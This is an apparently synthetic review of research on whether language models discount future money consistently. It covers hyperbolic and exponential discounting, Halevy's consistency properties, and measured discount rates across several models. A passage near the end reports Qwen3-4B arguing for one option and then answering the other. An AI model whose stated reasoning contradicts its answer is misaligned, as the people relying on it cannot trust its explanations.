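# Do language models judge consistently when the stated time horizon changes?

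## What it means to change the time horizon of a choice

An intertemporal choice is a choice between outcomes that arrive at different times, such as spending money now or saving it for retirement. Economists and psychologists study these choices mainly by offering people a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later. Researchers now put similar questions to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, because people have begun to use these systems for intertemporal choices. A prompt may also name a time horizon, the future moment at which someone will assess the outcomes. A model that judges consistently changes its answer when a different horizon gives a reason to, and otherwise keeps the same answer.

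Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, trace one pair of prompts in detail. Both prompts offer Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, a choice between $20,000 in six months and $500,000 in ten years. One prompt contains an extra sentence telling the model to pick the option with the greatest benefit for a horizon of eight months. The model chose the $20,000 with that sentence and the $500,000 without it.

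The answer changed, as it should have, because the half million cannot arrive within eight months and a chooser who must show a benefit by then has to take the smaller sum. Anyone who counted every changed answer as instability would have scored this one wrongly.

### Delay, horizon and wording

The delay of an outcome is the time from now until it arrives. In the pair above, the experimenters changed only the horizon and kept the delays at six months and ten years. If they had instead left out the horizon and moved the $20,000 from six months to three years, they would have changed a delay.

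A longer delay usually makes an outcome worth somewhat less, whereas a horizon is a cut-off after which nothing counts. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use the term temporal scope for the period over which a chooser weighs results, and the horizon is the end of that period. On their account, choosing an action that cannot take effect by the deadline is a failure of means-end reasoning, however patient the chooser is. In the example, both payments fall within a twenty-year horizon, so the choice depends on the sums and on what the chooser could do with the earlier money in the meantime.

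An experimenter can also reword a time without otherwise changing it, for example from "six months" to "half a year" or "26 weeks". But replacing a delay with a calendar date can change the content of the question as well as its form. "7 April 2027" means six months from now only to a reader who knows that today is 7 October 2026, and a model often doesn't know the current date unless the prompt gives it.

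### Discounting and the reversal of a choice

Discounting is the fall in an outcome's present value as its delay grows. Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, set out the three formulas that economists use most. Under exponential discounting, every day of delay removes the same proportion of the value:

V = A × δ^D

Here A is the amount, D is the delay in days and δ is a number slightly below 1. Under hyperbolic discounting the formula is

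V = A / (1 + kD)

where k, the discount rate, sets how steeply value falls with delay. A higher k means less patience. The hyperbolic curve drops fast over the first days and flattens later, which fits the common observation that people mind the wait from today to tomorrow more than the wait from day 365 to day 366.

A hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.01 per day can have $100 today or $120 in 30 days. The later sum is worth 120 / 1.3, or $92.31, so the chooser takes the $100. If both delays increase by 365 days, the $100 is worth 100 / 4.65, or $21.51, and the $120 is worth 120 / 4.95, or $24.24. The chooser now prefers to wait, although the amounts and the 30-day gap between the payments are unchanged.

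When both payments move back by 50 days, each is worth $66.7 and the chooser is indifferent; any longer shift favours the $120. Once the shift reaches 150 days, the chooser prefers the $120 whatever the value of k. The chooser would prefer the $100 only if the 30 extra days reduced value by more than a factor of 1.2, and under the hyperbolic formula that factor is always below (D + 30) / D, where D is the delay of the sooner payment in days. This limit is 1.2 at 150 days and 1.08 at 365 days. An experimenter who asked about these two sums only at distant dates would see every hyperbolic chooser wait, and so could not tell how patient any of them was.

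Exponential discounting cannot produce the reversal. Divide the value of the later sum by the value of the sooner one, with both payments moved back by s days:

(120 × δ^(s + 30)) / (100 × δ^s) = 1.2 × δ^30

The shift s has dropped out, so whichever payment is worth more at the start remains worth more after any shift. With δ = 0.9913, a chooser values $120 in 30 days at the same $92.3 as before and takes the $100. After a shift of 365 days, the $100 is worth $4.1 and the $120 is worth $3.8, so the chooser still takes the $100, and the ratio between the two values is unchanged.

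The last formula, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, is exponential except that it applies a one-time multiplier, β, to the value of everything that is not immediate. With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.999, the $120 in 30 days is worth $93.2, less than $100 today. If both payments are delayed by one day, the $120 is worth more than the $100, $93.1 to $79.9. Cheung (2024) explains in *Time Preference* that to detect a special preference for immediate payments, experimenters must compare choices in which the sooner payment is immediate with choices in which it is not. To detect the gradual flattening of the hyperbolic curve, they must vary the gap between the payments.

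### Three senses of consistency over time

Economists have often read such a reversal as a sign that the chooser will abandon a plan. The idea comes from Strotz (1955), who in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* imagined a person planning their consumption over a period and reconsidering the plan partway through. The best plan spreads consumption so that the last unit adds the same discounted satisfaction at every date. By the time the person reconsiders, every future date is closer and the discount weights have changed. The person will keep the plan only if the relative weight of any two future dates is still the same. This is true whenever they reconsider only if value falls at a constant rate with delay, as it does under exponential discounting. In Strotz's example, someone who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the decision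 in 1957 if the two years still have the same relative importance.

The argument assumes that the weight of an outcome depends on how far it is from the present. Strotz contrasted this with weight that depends on the calendar date. He might look forward to champagne on 26 September because the day is near or because it is his birthday. If the reason is his birthday, the weight does not change as the date approaches.

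In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) distinguished three properties that earlier work had tended to treat as one. The table presents each property as a pair of questions. A chooser has the property if their answers to the two questions always agree, whatever the sums and dates.

| Property | One question | The other question |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | Asked today: $100 today or $105 in one week? | Asked today: $100 in four weeks or $105 in five weeks? |
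| Time invariance | Asked today: $100 today or $105 in one week? | Asked four weeks from now: $100 at once or $105 a week later? |
| Time consistency | Asked today: $100 in four weeks or $105 in five weeks? | Asked four weeks from now: $100 at once or $105 a week later? |

Time consistency concerns choices made at two moments between the same payments on the same dates, whereas stationarity concerns choices made at one moment when the payment dates change. Halevy proves that any two of the three properties imply the third. The table shows why, because each question occurs in two rows, so if the answers agree in two rows, they must agree in the third. A failure of stationarity therefore implies a failure of time consistency only if the chooser is time invariant.

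Stationarity and time consistency do not always occur together. The essay *Time consistency and stationarity* describes someone whose preference about wine on day 10 violates stationarity, even though the person's later self agrees about whether wine on day 10 is better than none. Halevy also found this among students at the University of British Columbia, who chose between payments a week apart and then chose again four weeks later. In the $100 questions, 51 of the 117 students in the main analysis gave non-stationary answers, but 15 of those 51 were time consistent. Of the 66 with stationary answers, 25 were time inconsistent. Judging time consistency by whether the first-session answers were stationary would therefore have misclassified 40 of the 117 students, about a third.

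Experiments on language models nearly always end after the first session. The researcher sends one prompt about today and 30 days, another about 365 and 395 days, and compares the answers. Both prompts place the chooser at the same moment, so the comparison tests only stationarity. Adding a sentence such as "a year has now passed" tests how the model responds to a description of a later date. It does not test time consistency in the economists' sense, because no earlier plan has come due.

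Assuming time invariance for a model is reasonable in one narrow setting, where the weights are frozen and the prompt contains no date. Next year's question about "$100 today" is then the same string of text as this year's, and the model will answer it with the same probabilities. A model that failed stationarity in this setting would contradict, a year later, the advice it gave at the start. Most deployed assistants do not fit this setting, because their prompts may include the current date or earlier conversations, and their developers replace the underlying model. An experimenter would have to check whether time invariance holds for them.

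### Which changes of answer reason permits

Interest is the simplest reason to prefer money sooner. At 5 per cent a year, $100 grows to about $100.40 in 30 days, so interest alone would not justify taking $100 now over $120 in 30 days. The hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.01 would want $130 to wait, far more than any ordinary return would provide. In the prompts from Rios-Sialer and colleagues, someone who took the $20,000 would have to earn about 40 per cent a year for nine and a half years to match the $500,000, so the long-term option is a sound default when no horizon applies.

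Risk of non-payment can produce the reversal without any impatience. Suppose money today is certain, but one in five promised payments is never made, whatever its date. A perfectly patient chooser values $120 in 30 days at $96 and takes $100 today. If both payments are delayed by a year, they are worth $96 and $80, and the chooser waits for the larger one. This one-off reduction for risk has the same effect as β = 0.8 in the quasi-hyperbolic formula. Halevy offers this as an explanation for students whose answers were non-stationary but time consistent. Such a student might at first doubt that the experimenter will pay, yet be willing to wait one more week for a payment that is sure to be available in four weeks. Cheung adds that immediate money is less trouble to collect, and that experiments that don't account for such differences will overstate how impatient people are.

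A person's need for cash also matters. In Halevy's main experiment, 25 students always chose the immediate $100 in at least one of the lists that offered it, and only four of them were time invariant. Halevy links this pattern to a shortage of cash. If a prompt mentions rent due on Friday, a model can reasonably recommend taking $100 today but waiting when both payments are a year away. If the prompt doesn't describe the user's circumstances, the model has to guess them, and its guess may reasonably depend on the dates, since a person who asks about money today may need it today.

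The clearest case is a deadline that one option misses, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested on 30 models. Even here, the right choice depends on how one reads the prompt. A promise of $500,000 in ten years has some value after eight months if the holder can sell it. The experimenters take "benefit" to mean money received, which is the natural reading of a choice between two payments. A prompt that ruled out selling the promise would remove the ambiguity.

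Other changes don't justify a different answer, because they carry no information about the payments. Examples are listing the two payments in a different order, labelling them "x" and "y" instead of "a" and "b", and writing "half a year" instead of "six months". If the answer depends on any of these, at least one of the two answers did not come from the amounts and the times.

Two kinds of change are harder to classify. One is a change of scenario, such as telling the model that it advises a household or sits on a committee. A household may need cash sooner than an institution does, so the role can carry relevant information. If the scenario also asks for long-term thinking, the model ought to follow that instruction. The other is the hyperbolic reversal when the prompt gives no hint of risk or need. Halevy finds no inherent inconsistency in the two answers, and Strotz saw nothing "patently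 irrational" in a person whose best plan changes, provided that the person takes the prospect of the change into account. In people, reversals may also have other explanations, such as the difficulty of comparing delayed sums. A reversal in a model's answers therefore needs explaining, but it is weaker evidence of a defect than a flip caused by order.

### How experimenters put the question

Most studies use forced choice, in which the prompt requires the model to name one of the listed options. Rios-Sialer and colleagues favour this method because it separates preference from effort and planning, and because the answer is a single token that they can compare across prompts. The method loses detail, however, because a model that assigns 51 per cent probability to an option may return the same letter as a model that assigns it 99 per cent.

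Repeated sampling recovers some of that detail. Language models assign a probability to each possible next token, and the software ordinarily picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Running a prompt fifty times shows how often the model gives each answer. Some researchers instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Repeating the prompt is then pointless, and a shift in an answer's probability from 51 to 49 per cent appears as a complete reversal. Rios-Sialer and colleagues, who used greedy decoding for their questionnaire on discounting, caution that answers may differ under random sampling.

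Swapping the order of the options also helps avoid mistaking a position bias for indecision. A model that always picks the first option will choose the later payment half the time across a balanced set of prompts, so it will look undecided. Order stability is the share of prompt pairs in which the same option wins after the swap. It is zero for this model, about 50 per cent for a model that chooses at random, and close to 100 per cent for a model with a firm preference.

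To measure a discount rate, the experimenter must find the indifference point, the later amount that a chooser values as much as a given amount now. One method is a choice list, in which one sum stays fixed while the other changes step by step. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a model's answers to a list with both payments in the future. The later payment was 20 cents in four weeks, and the payment in one week fell from 20 cents downward. The model chose the earlier payment down to 17 cents and switched to the later one at 16. If the model discounts hyperbolically, its discount rate k is between about 0.009 and 0.013 per day. An exponential curve would fit a single switch equally well, so distinguishing the two forms requires more lists with other delays.

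When asked in the same transcript why it switched, the model wrote that the earlier payment came "one week earlier", when the gap was three weeks, and then gave the correct gap a sentence later. It also described its pattern as typical of people who discount hyperbolically. Such explanations may repeat what economists write about people's choices, and they are poor evidence of how the model reached its answer.

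A grid of separate choices can replace the list. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) always offered the sooner payment today, while the later payment was about $25, $55 or $85 and came after various delays. This design can show the shape of a discount curve, but it cannot show whether moving both payments back by the same time reverses a choice, because the sooner payment is always today. It can also be used to check something more basic, that a larger premium makes waiting more likely and a longer delay makes it less likely, as any form of discounting implies. The curves fitted to most of the models tested did not follow this pattern.

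That failure matters for the quickest method, the staircase, in which each answer determines the next offer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues hold the immediate sum and the delay constant and search for the later amount at which the answer flips, halving the interval up to 20 times. Cheung notes that some economists worry human subjects will misreport early on to get better offers later. That worry is smaller for a model that sees each offer in a fresh conversation. But the search works only if there is a single amount below which the model takes the money now and above which it waits. If the model's answers switch back and forth as the amount rises, the search can still return an exact dollar figure, but starting from a different amount could produce a different figure.

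## Money now or more money later: measured discount curves

An experimenter can see whether the answers form a pattern at all by asking about a whole range of amounts instead of searching for one switching point. Repeating this at several delays gives a discount curve, which shows how much a dollar received in one month, one year or five years is worth today.

### From single choices to a curve

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave language models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum, from $500 to $30,000, after a delay of 1 to 60 months. The later sums below $1,000 act as a check, since anyone who prefers more money and dislikes waiting will take $1,000 today over $500 in a year.

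The calculation begins with one delay. Suppose, to use invented answers, that the delay is 12 months and a model picks the later payment in 5 per cent of runs when it is $1,000, 14 per cent when it is $1,200, 65 per cent when it is $1,600 and 95 per cent when it is $2,000. The experimenter fits a logistic function to these shares, which is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1:

P(later) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × m))

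Here m is the later sum as a multiple of $1,000, and a and b set the position and steepness of the S. For these answers a is −9 and b is 6. The probability is one half when a + b × m equals zero, so m is 1.5 and the indifference point is $1,500. A dollar that arrives in 12 months therefore counts as 1 / 1.5 dollars today, or about 67 cents.

Repeating this at each of the other delays gives a series of points, and the experimenter can then test which formula fits them best. One point is not enough to decide, because a hyperbolic curve passes through it if k is 0.0417 per month (about 0.0014 per day) and an exponential curve passes through it if δ is 0.967 per month. The two curves predict different indifference points at other delays.

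| Delay | Hyperbolic curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $1,042 | $1,034 |
| 12 months | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 24 months | $2,000 | $2,250 |
| 60 months | $3,500 | $7,594 |

Most of the information about the curve's shape comes from the long delays. In practice, the experimenter fits each formula to all the points together and compares the formulas by mean absolute error, the average distance between the points and the curve.

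Taking the reciprocal assumes that $1,500 is worth one and a half times as much as $1,000. If value grew with the square root of the sum, $1,500 would be worth only 1.22 times as much, and the delayed dollar would be worth 82 cents rather than 67. The curve would then overstate the chooser's impatience.

The reciprocal also leaves out the steepness of the S-shaped curve, which carries much of the information about consistency. A second model with a at −0.9 and b at 0.6 would have the same $1,500 indifference point and the same discount curve, but it would pick $500 in a year over $1,000 today in 35 per cent of runs.

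Order effects can produce such a flat S. In their main experiments, Mazeika and colleagues ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results. They interpret always answering "A" as a learned way to express indifference when the prompt demands a letter. Their evidence is that averaging over the two orders helps their fitted models predict held-out choices. That interpretation may be right for two unrelated outcomes of similar value. But when the later sum rises step by step, a model should be indifferent only near one amount. If it answers "A" in both orders for every later sum from $1,200 to $4,000, the fitted logistic curve will still give a single indifference point somewhere in that range.

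### The hyperbolic fit for GPT-4o

Mazeika and colleagues found that a hyperbolic curve fit the points closely for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while an exponential curve fit poorly. They also compared models using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, as a measure of capability. As MMLU scores rose, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit got worse. Less random answering in the stronger models would not explain this, because it should have improved both fits.

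However, Mazeika and colleagues left out of the main analysis any model whose answers did not produce a consistent discount curve. This is reasonable for comparing the shapes of curves, but it removes the cases that would show models judging inconsistently. The trend therefore shows how the curves of stronger models differ from those of weaker ones, but not how many models have a consistent curve.

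Mazeika and colleagues also infer from the hyperbolic shape of larger models' discount curves that these models "place considerable weight on future value". They note that people tend to discount hyperbolically too, and that this form gives more weight to long-term outcomes. But the weight also depends on the discount rate, k. With k at 0.0417 per month, a dollar in five years is worth 29 cents today. With k at 1 per month, the curve is still hyperbolic, but the dollar is worth only 1.6 cents. An exponential chooser who discounts at 5 per cent a year values the same dollar at 78 cents.

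A hyperbolic curve gives more weight to the distant future only when compared with an exponential curve that falls equally fast at the start. Supporting a claim about how much weight a model gives to future value requires the fitted discount parameter k or the indifference points, and something to compare them with.

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) made that comparison earlier, in *LLM economicus?*, and got the opposite result. They offered nine models a choice between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and a sum between $0 and $1,000 now. They asked each of 217 questions 100 times and looked for the immediate sum at which a model chose each option half the time. That sum is the present value the model placed on the delayed $1,000.

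A hyperbolic curve explained 99 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's switching points, 97 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo and 57 per cent for Gemini 1.0 Pro. All three models discounted more steeply, giving future money less weight, than the people in the 1991 psychology experiment on which Ross and colleagues based their design.

The other six models failed a competence test. To pass, a model had to value $1,000 less as its delay grew and prefer any later sum to nothing now. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two versions of LLaMA 2 sometimes chose $0 now over a positive sum later. Mistral 7B and the smallest LLaMA 2 model sometimes valued the $1,000 more after a longer wait than after a shorter one. Results from these 2023 models are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that an exclusion rule can remove many of the models in a study. Ross and colleagues say they cannot rule out memorisation,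 since the training text may include the original human experiments. If it does, a human-like curve could partly repeat published results.

### Implied interest rates in later models

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) includes a patience test of 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model had to choose for a user between $100 right now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years, and explain its reasoning. The later sums rose in small steps, for example from $101 to $120 in one-dollar steps at one year and from $111 to $250 at five years, which made 240 different questions. Each model answered every question 20 times, with the order of the options reversed in half of the repetitions, for a total of 4,800 answers.

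Fish and colleagues calculated two scores from these answers. The first is the annual interest rate that best matches the model's choices. A chooser who applied a fixed rate without error would always take the $100 when the later sum was below a certain amount and always wait when it was above, so a graph of their choices would have a single vertical step. The researchers tried every rate from 0 to 20 per cent in steps of 0.1 and kept the one whose steps were closest to the model's actual choices. The second score, reliability, is 1 minus the average distance that remains between the choices and those steps. A reliability of 0.80 means that the model's share of later choices differs from the perfect step by 20 percentage points on average. A model that chose at random would be 50 points away from any step, so the useful range of this score starts at about 0.5.

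A separate competence test used the same prompt with an added sentence saying that the user wanted decisions consistent with a given interest rate, such as 10 per cent a year, continuously compounded. At that rate $100 grows to $110.52 in a year, so the correct answer is to choose $100 now over $110 in a year, but to wait for $111. Fish and colleagues used rates from 1 to 20 per cent and, for each, tested the two later sums just below the cut-off and the two just above it. The 15 models that took this test were right in at least 94 per cent of cases.

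| Model | Best-fitting annual rate | Reliability | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Fish and colleagues illustrate the change between generations with two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices fit a discount rate of 11.4 per cent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fit 6.8 per cent, so the later model accepts a smaller reward for waiting. Its choices also switch more sharply, averaging 9 points from the perfect step instead of 20. At 11.4 per cent, $100 now is worth as much as $177 in five years, and at 6.8 per cent as much as $140. If each model followed its overall rate, the older one would advise a user to take $100 now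 over $150 in five years, and the newer one would advise the same user to wait. Halevy's property of time invariance would fail here because the developer had replaced the model.

Across all 16 models, newer models tended to be more reliable, but their discount rates did not steadily rise or fall. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate is about twice that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its reliability is lower. Both models scored 1.00 for competence, so an inability to do the arithmetic cannot explain Gemini 3 Pro Preview's less regular choices. When the prompt supplies a rate, the models apply it almost without error. Their answers vary when they have to choose a rate themselves, so a user can get mostly consistent answers by stating one.

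These rates are far lower than the steep discounting that Ross and colleagues reported. Newer models may be one reason, but the prompts also differed. Fish and colleagues asked the model to choose on a user's behalf and to think the decision through, which may have led it to compare the options with ordinary investment returns. Ross and colleagues presented the options as the model's own and asked for the answer before the reason.

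The range of sums also limits what the patience test can detect. The hyperbolic chooser of the previous section, with k = 0.01 per day, would want $130 to wait 30 days, but the test never offers more than $105 for a one-month wait. That chooser would take the $100 in all 240 questions, and the best available estimate of its discount rate would be 20 per cent, far below the true rate. No model in the study came near that 20 per cent ceiling overall, so the limit probably did not distort the results much.

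The overall rate is a single figure for all four delays, so it also does not show the shape of the curve. An exponential chooser has the same annual rate at every delay, while the hyperbolic chooser from the worked example, with k = 0.0417 per month, has a continuously compounded rate of 49 per cent at one month, 41 per cent at one year and 25 per cent at five years. Fish and colleagues say the finding of Mazeika and colleagues suggests "potential" hyperbolic discounting, and GPT-4o's overall rate of 6.7 per cent neither confirms nor contradicts that finding.

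Fish and colleagues tested whether the discount rates depended on incidental details of the prompt by adding a sentence giving the user's name. They tried 36 names on six models, at a single delay. Differences between models accounted for 97.9 per cent of the variation in the rates, and the names had no significant overall effect. This is good evidence that an irrelevant personal detail has little effect on these models' answers. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of changing the question itself, because the sums, the delay and the way of asking stayed the same.

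### Surfaces that slope the wrong way

*Sparks of Rationality* gives a much less orderly picture, from smaller models with openly available weights. Its experimenters fitted a single surface to each model's choices in place of a separate S for each delay:

P(later) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ × d + b₂ × r))

Here d is the number of days between the two payments, and r is the premium, the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the sooner one. For an impatient chooser, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, so the line through the combinations of d and r at which the chooser waits half the time slopes upwards.

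For Qwen3-4B the line sloped downwards, even when the model wrote out a chain of thought before answering. For example, an invented surface with b₀ = −1, b₁ = 0.005 and b₂ = 4 describes a chooser who would want a premium of 21 per cent to wait 30 days but only 2.5 per cent to wait 180 days. No discount rate produces this pattern.

Most of the other models, including several that reason before they answer, also lacked the regular surface expected for delays. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which required larger premiums for longer gaps with or without a chain of thought, although the premium for a given delay differed between the two settings. Reasoning helped much more on gambles. With a chain of thought, Qwen3-4B switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout overtook the sure sum. The irregular surface for delays therefore does not reflect a general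 inability to compare two numbers.

The irregular surfaces are somewhat weaker evidence of incoherence than they seem, because the questions offer very large premiums for the time spent waiting. One sample question offers $11 today or $25 in seven days. Even choosing $25 in 180 days, the longest delay, over $24 today would earn more than 8 per cent a year. Someone with GPT-5's discount rate of 4.9 per cent would therefore wait in almost every question. If a model nearly always waits, the fitted slopes depend on a few stray answers and may be positive or negative by chance. The data are also sparse in the part of the experiment with the widest range of delays, where each delay is paired with only two sooner amounts at each of the three payment sizes.

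These objections would explain why a patient model produces a flat or erratic surface, but not why a model turns down large premiums over short gaps and accepts small ones over long gaps. Readers need the raw shares of later choices as well as the fitted lines to tell these cases apart. Model size may also partly explain the contrast with *EconEvals*, in which Fish and colleagues tested leading commercial systems and set the later sums close to the returns an investor might expect.

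### Testing for a reversal

When a discount curve fits well, the model's answers to one form of question change with amount and delay in an orderly way. A good fit rules out that the model values money more the longer it takes to arrive, but the model's choice may still reverse when both payments are delayed by the same additional time.

The chooser with k = 0.0417 per month values $1,400 in 12 months at $933 and so takes $1,000 now. If both payments are delayed by another 48 months, the $1,000 is worth $333 and the $1,400 is worth $400, so the chooser waits for the larger payment. A model with the same curve should also switch. But Mazeika and colleagues, Fish and colleagues, and Ross and colleagues always made the sooner payment immediate, so their curves can predict a reversal, but their experiments did not test for one.

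The prediction could easily be wrong, because a simple rule of thumb produces the same curve. Suppose a model divides the percentage premium by the number of years to wait, without compounding, and accepts the later payment if the result is at least 50 per cent. Its indifference point against $1,000 now is $1,500 after one year, $2,000 after two and $3,500 after five. These are the values in the hyperbolic column of the first table. The rule matches the hyperbolic curve at any delay because it is equivalent to accepting the later payment when m is at least 1 + kD.

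A model that follows the rule and a hyperbolic chooser make different choices once the sooner payment is also in the future. Waiting a further 12 months for an extra $400 on top of $1,000 returns 40 per cent a year, whether the wait begins today or in four years, so the model takes the $1,000 both times. Its hyperbolic curve would come from simple-interest arithmetic, and it would never show the preference reversal that economists associate with such a curve.

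*Sparks of Rationality* already includes questions that could separate the two. Besides the questions with an immediate sooner payment, it has a second set that offers the same two sums, two weeks apart, with the sooner payment today, in two weeks or in four weeks. The fitted surface does not distinguish these three cases, because its formula contains only the gap between the payments.

Comparing the three cases directly would test for a reversal, but only in models that discount steeply. For one pair of sums, $10 and $12, a hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.02 per day would take $10 today over $12 in two weeks, but would wait for the $12 if the payments came in four and six weeks. With k = 0.01, the chooser would wait both times, and so would any model whose choices fit the rates in *EconEvals*.

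## The same time preference measured in different ways

A discount rate describes a person or model well only if about the same rate fits their answers to different sets of questions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B's rate in two ways. On a standard psychological questionnaire, it was 0.0025 per day, about a fifth of the rate for people who took the same questionnaire. When they searched for the exact sum at which the model changed its answer, the median rate was 0.018 per day, seven times as high. $100 in 30 days is worth $93 today at the lower rate and $65 at the higher one.

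### A questionnaire and a search on the same items

The psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues developed the Monetary Choice Questionnaire to measure how steeply people discount. Each of its 27 items offers a smaller sum today or a larger sum later, for example $31 today or $85 in 7 days. A hyperbolic chooser is indifferent between those two payments when

k = (85 / 31 − 1) / 7 = 0.249

A chooser with a lower k waits for the $85, and one with a higher k takes the $31. To score a questionnaire, the researcher tries a series of k values, counts how many of the 27 answers each value predicts, and keeps the value that predicts the most.

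The discount rate that best fit Qwen3-4B's answers was 0.0025, which predicted 24 of the 27. The larger Qwen3-8B had a rate of 0.0016, as did a Gemini model and a Claude model. In Kirby's study, the rate was 0.013 for people who did not use drugs and 0.025 for people in treatment for heroin addiction.

The search applies the staircase described earlier to each item in turn, with later sums of up to 20 times the immediate one. Suppose a model takes $31 today over $31 in a week but would wait for $620, the upper limit for that item. The next offer is halfway between, at about $326. If the model waits for that too, the next is about $178, and ten such halvings narrow the range containing the switching point to less than a dollar. A switching point of $60 would imply a k of (60 / 31 − 1) / 7, or 0.13.

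Qwen3-4B had a switching point on 26 of the 27 items. The median k was 0.018, but the mean was 0.076 and the highest value was 0.657, so a few items had far higher rates than the rest.

Both results can be true of the same model, because a questionnaire answer only sets an upper or lower limit on k. A model that waits for $85 instead of taking $31 has a k below 0.249 on that item. Its switching point could be $32, as a k of 0.0025 predicts, or it could be $60. A model that takes $54 today over $55 in 117 days has a k above 0.00016. It might wait for $70, which fits a k of 0.0025, or only for $168, which fits 0.018. A single k can therefore predict nearly all of a model's questionnaire answers even when it predicts the model's switching points badly.

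Some variation between items is normal, because the sums differ between items and people discount small sums more steeply than large ones, an effect economists have documented many times. A rule of thumb could also produce widely different rates. A model that waited whenever the later sum was at least 50 per cent larger, whatever the delay, would have a k of 0.071 on a 7-day item and 0.003 on a 160-day item. Its answers would follow a regular pattern that no single k could describe. Plotting the switching points against the delays would show whether Qwen3-4B follows a rule like this or has no regular pattern.

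Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude from the search that the models lack the stable preferences of human choosers. Their results support the claim that no single k fits Qwen3-4B, but the comparison with people is weaker. The human consistency rates of 94 and 96 per cent come from the questionnaire, on which the models scored between 85 and 93 per cent. Without a search on human subjects, nobody can tell whether people's switching points would be more consistent than the models'.

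They also fault the models because a one-dollar change in the offer can reverse a decision. But they used greedy decoding, so any model with a fixed switching point would reverse its decision when a one-dollar change crossed that point, however coherent its preferences were.

### Reasoning first, and playing a role

The questionnaire figures for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B come from runs in which the model answered with one word, "now" or "later". Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeated the search with a chain of thought before the answer. They also tried two personas. The default was a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances, and the other was a 36-year-old in outpatient treatment after about eight years of heroin use, which matches the patients in Kirby's study.

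| Model and persona | Questionnaire k | Items with a switch, one-word answer | Median k | Items with a switch, reasoning first | Median k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, default | 0.0025 | 26 of 27 | 0.018 | 10 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | 0.0041 | 24 of 27 | 0.033 | 3 of 27 | 0.117 |
| Qwen3-8B, default | 0.0016 | 8 of 27 | 0.057 | 12 of 27 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | 0.0025 | 9 of 27 | 0.002 | 13 of 27 | 0.012 |

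Reasoning made the smaller model much less responsive to money. With the default persona and a chain of thought, Qwen3-4B took $31 today over $85 in a week, partly because of "potential inflation". It then took $31 today over $620 in a week, with the stated reason that immediate money can meet immediate needs. This implies a k above 2.7, from (620 / 31 − 1) / 7, so $100 in a week is worth less than $5 today. No plausible inflation or investment opportunity would justify that choice for someone with a stable job.

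The medians in the table exclude items without a switching point, so they understate this effect. If Qwen3-4B refused to wait on all 17 of its excluded items, its median across the whole questionnaire would be above 0.1 instead of 0.037. Refusing 20 times the money implies a rate of at least 0.1 even when the wait is six months.

Reasoning had the opposite effect in Qwen3-8B, raising the number of switching points from 8 to 12 with the default persona and from 9 to 13 with the heroin persona. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe Qwen3-8B's reasoning as weighing the options, whereas the smaller model repeated a formula about immediate access.

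They interpret a missing switching point as extreme impatience, but this can't be right for every item. When Qwen3-8B reasoned as the heroin user, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original items, and the search found no switching point on 14. Since the model took the money today on only five items, it must have waited on at least nine of those 14, and the search never found a sum low enough to make it switch. On one item, the model preferred $54 in 117 days to $54 today, a choice that a positive discount rate can't produce, and said that the delay might help with impulse control.

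The heroin persona is a legitimate reason for a different answer. It raised both models' questionnaire rates by about 60 per cent, whereas the patients' rate was about twice that of other people. In the search, it also made Qwen3-4B less patient, but Qwen3-8B's median rate fell from 0.057 to 0.002, even without a chain of thought. This is weak evidence that the persona made Qwen3-8B more patient, because the two medians come from only eight and nine items, and perhaps not the same ones. Still, an experimenter could report opposite persona effects from the same model depending on whether they used the questionnaire or the search.

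When the larger model reasoned, it often wrote about building better habits and staying on track with recovery. A real patient could think this way, but Kirby's patients were also in treatment and still discounted steeply. The model seems to have portrayed what people hope to get from treatment, and its answers would mislead a researcher who used them in place of patients' answers.

Some of the reasoning contradicts the answer that follows it. As the heroin user, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today to $280 in 19 days, explained why, and then answered "later". On another item, which offered $47 today or $924 in 160 days, it argued for the $47 and answered "now". With $925 as the later payment, it gave almost the same argument but answered "later". That switch implies a k of 0.117, which is also the table's median for this condition, where only three items had a switching point. So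 the median, which looks like a preference, appears to come from an answer the model had just argued against.

### Telling a model to favour the future or the present

A persona affects patience indirectly, whereas *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* directly instructed 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. It used the choice list described earlier, in which the payment due in one week falls from 20 cents to 13 over eight questions. Each model returned only the number of the first question at which it preferred to wait.

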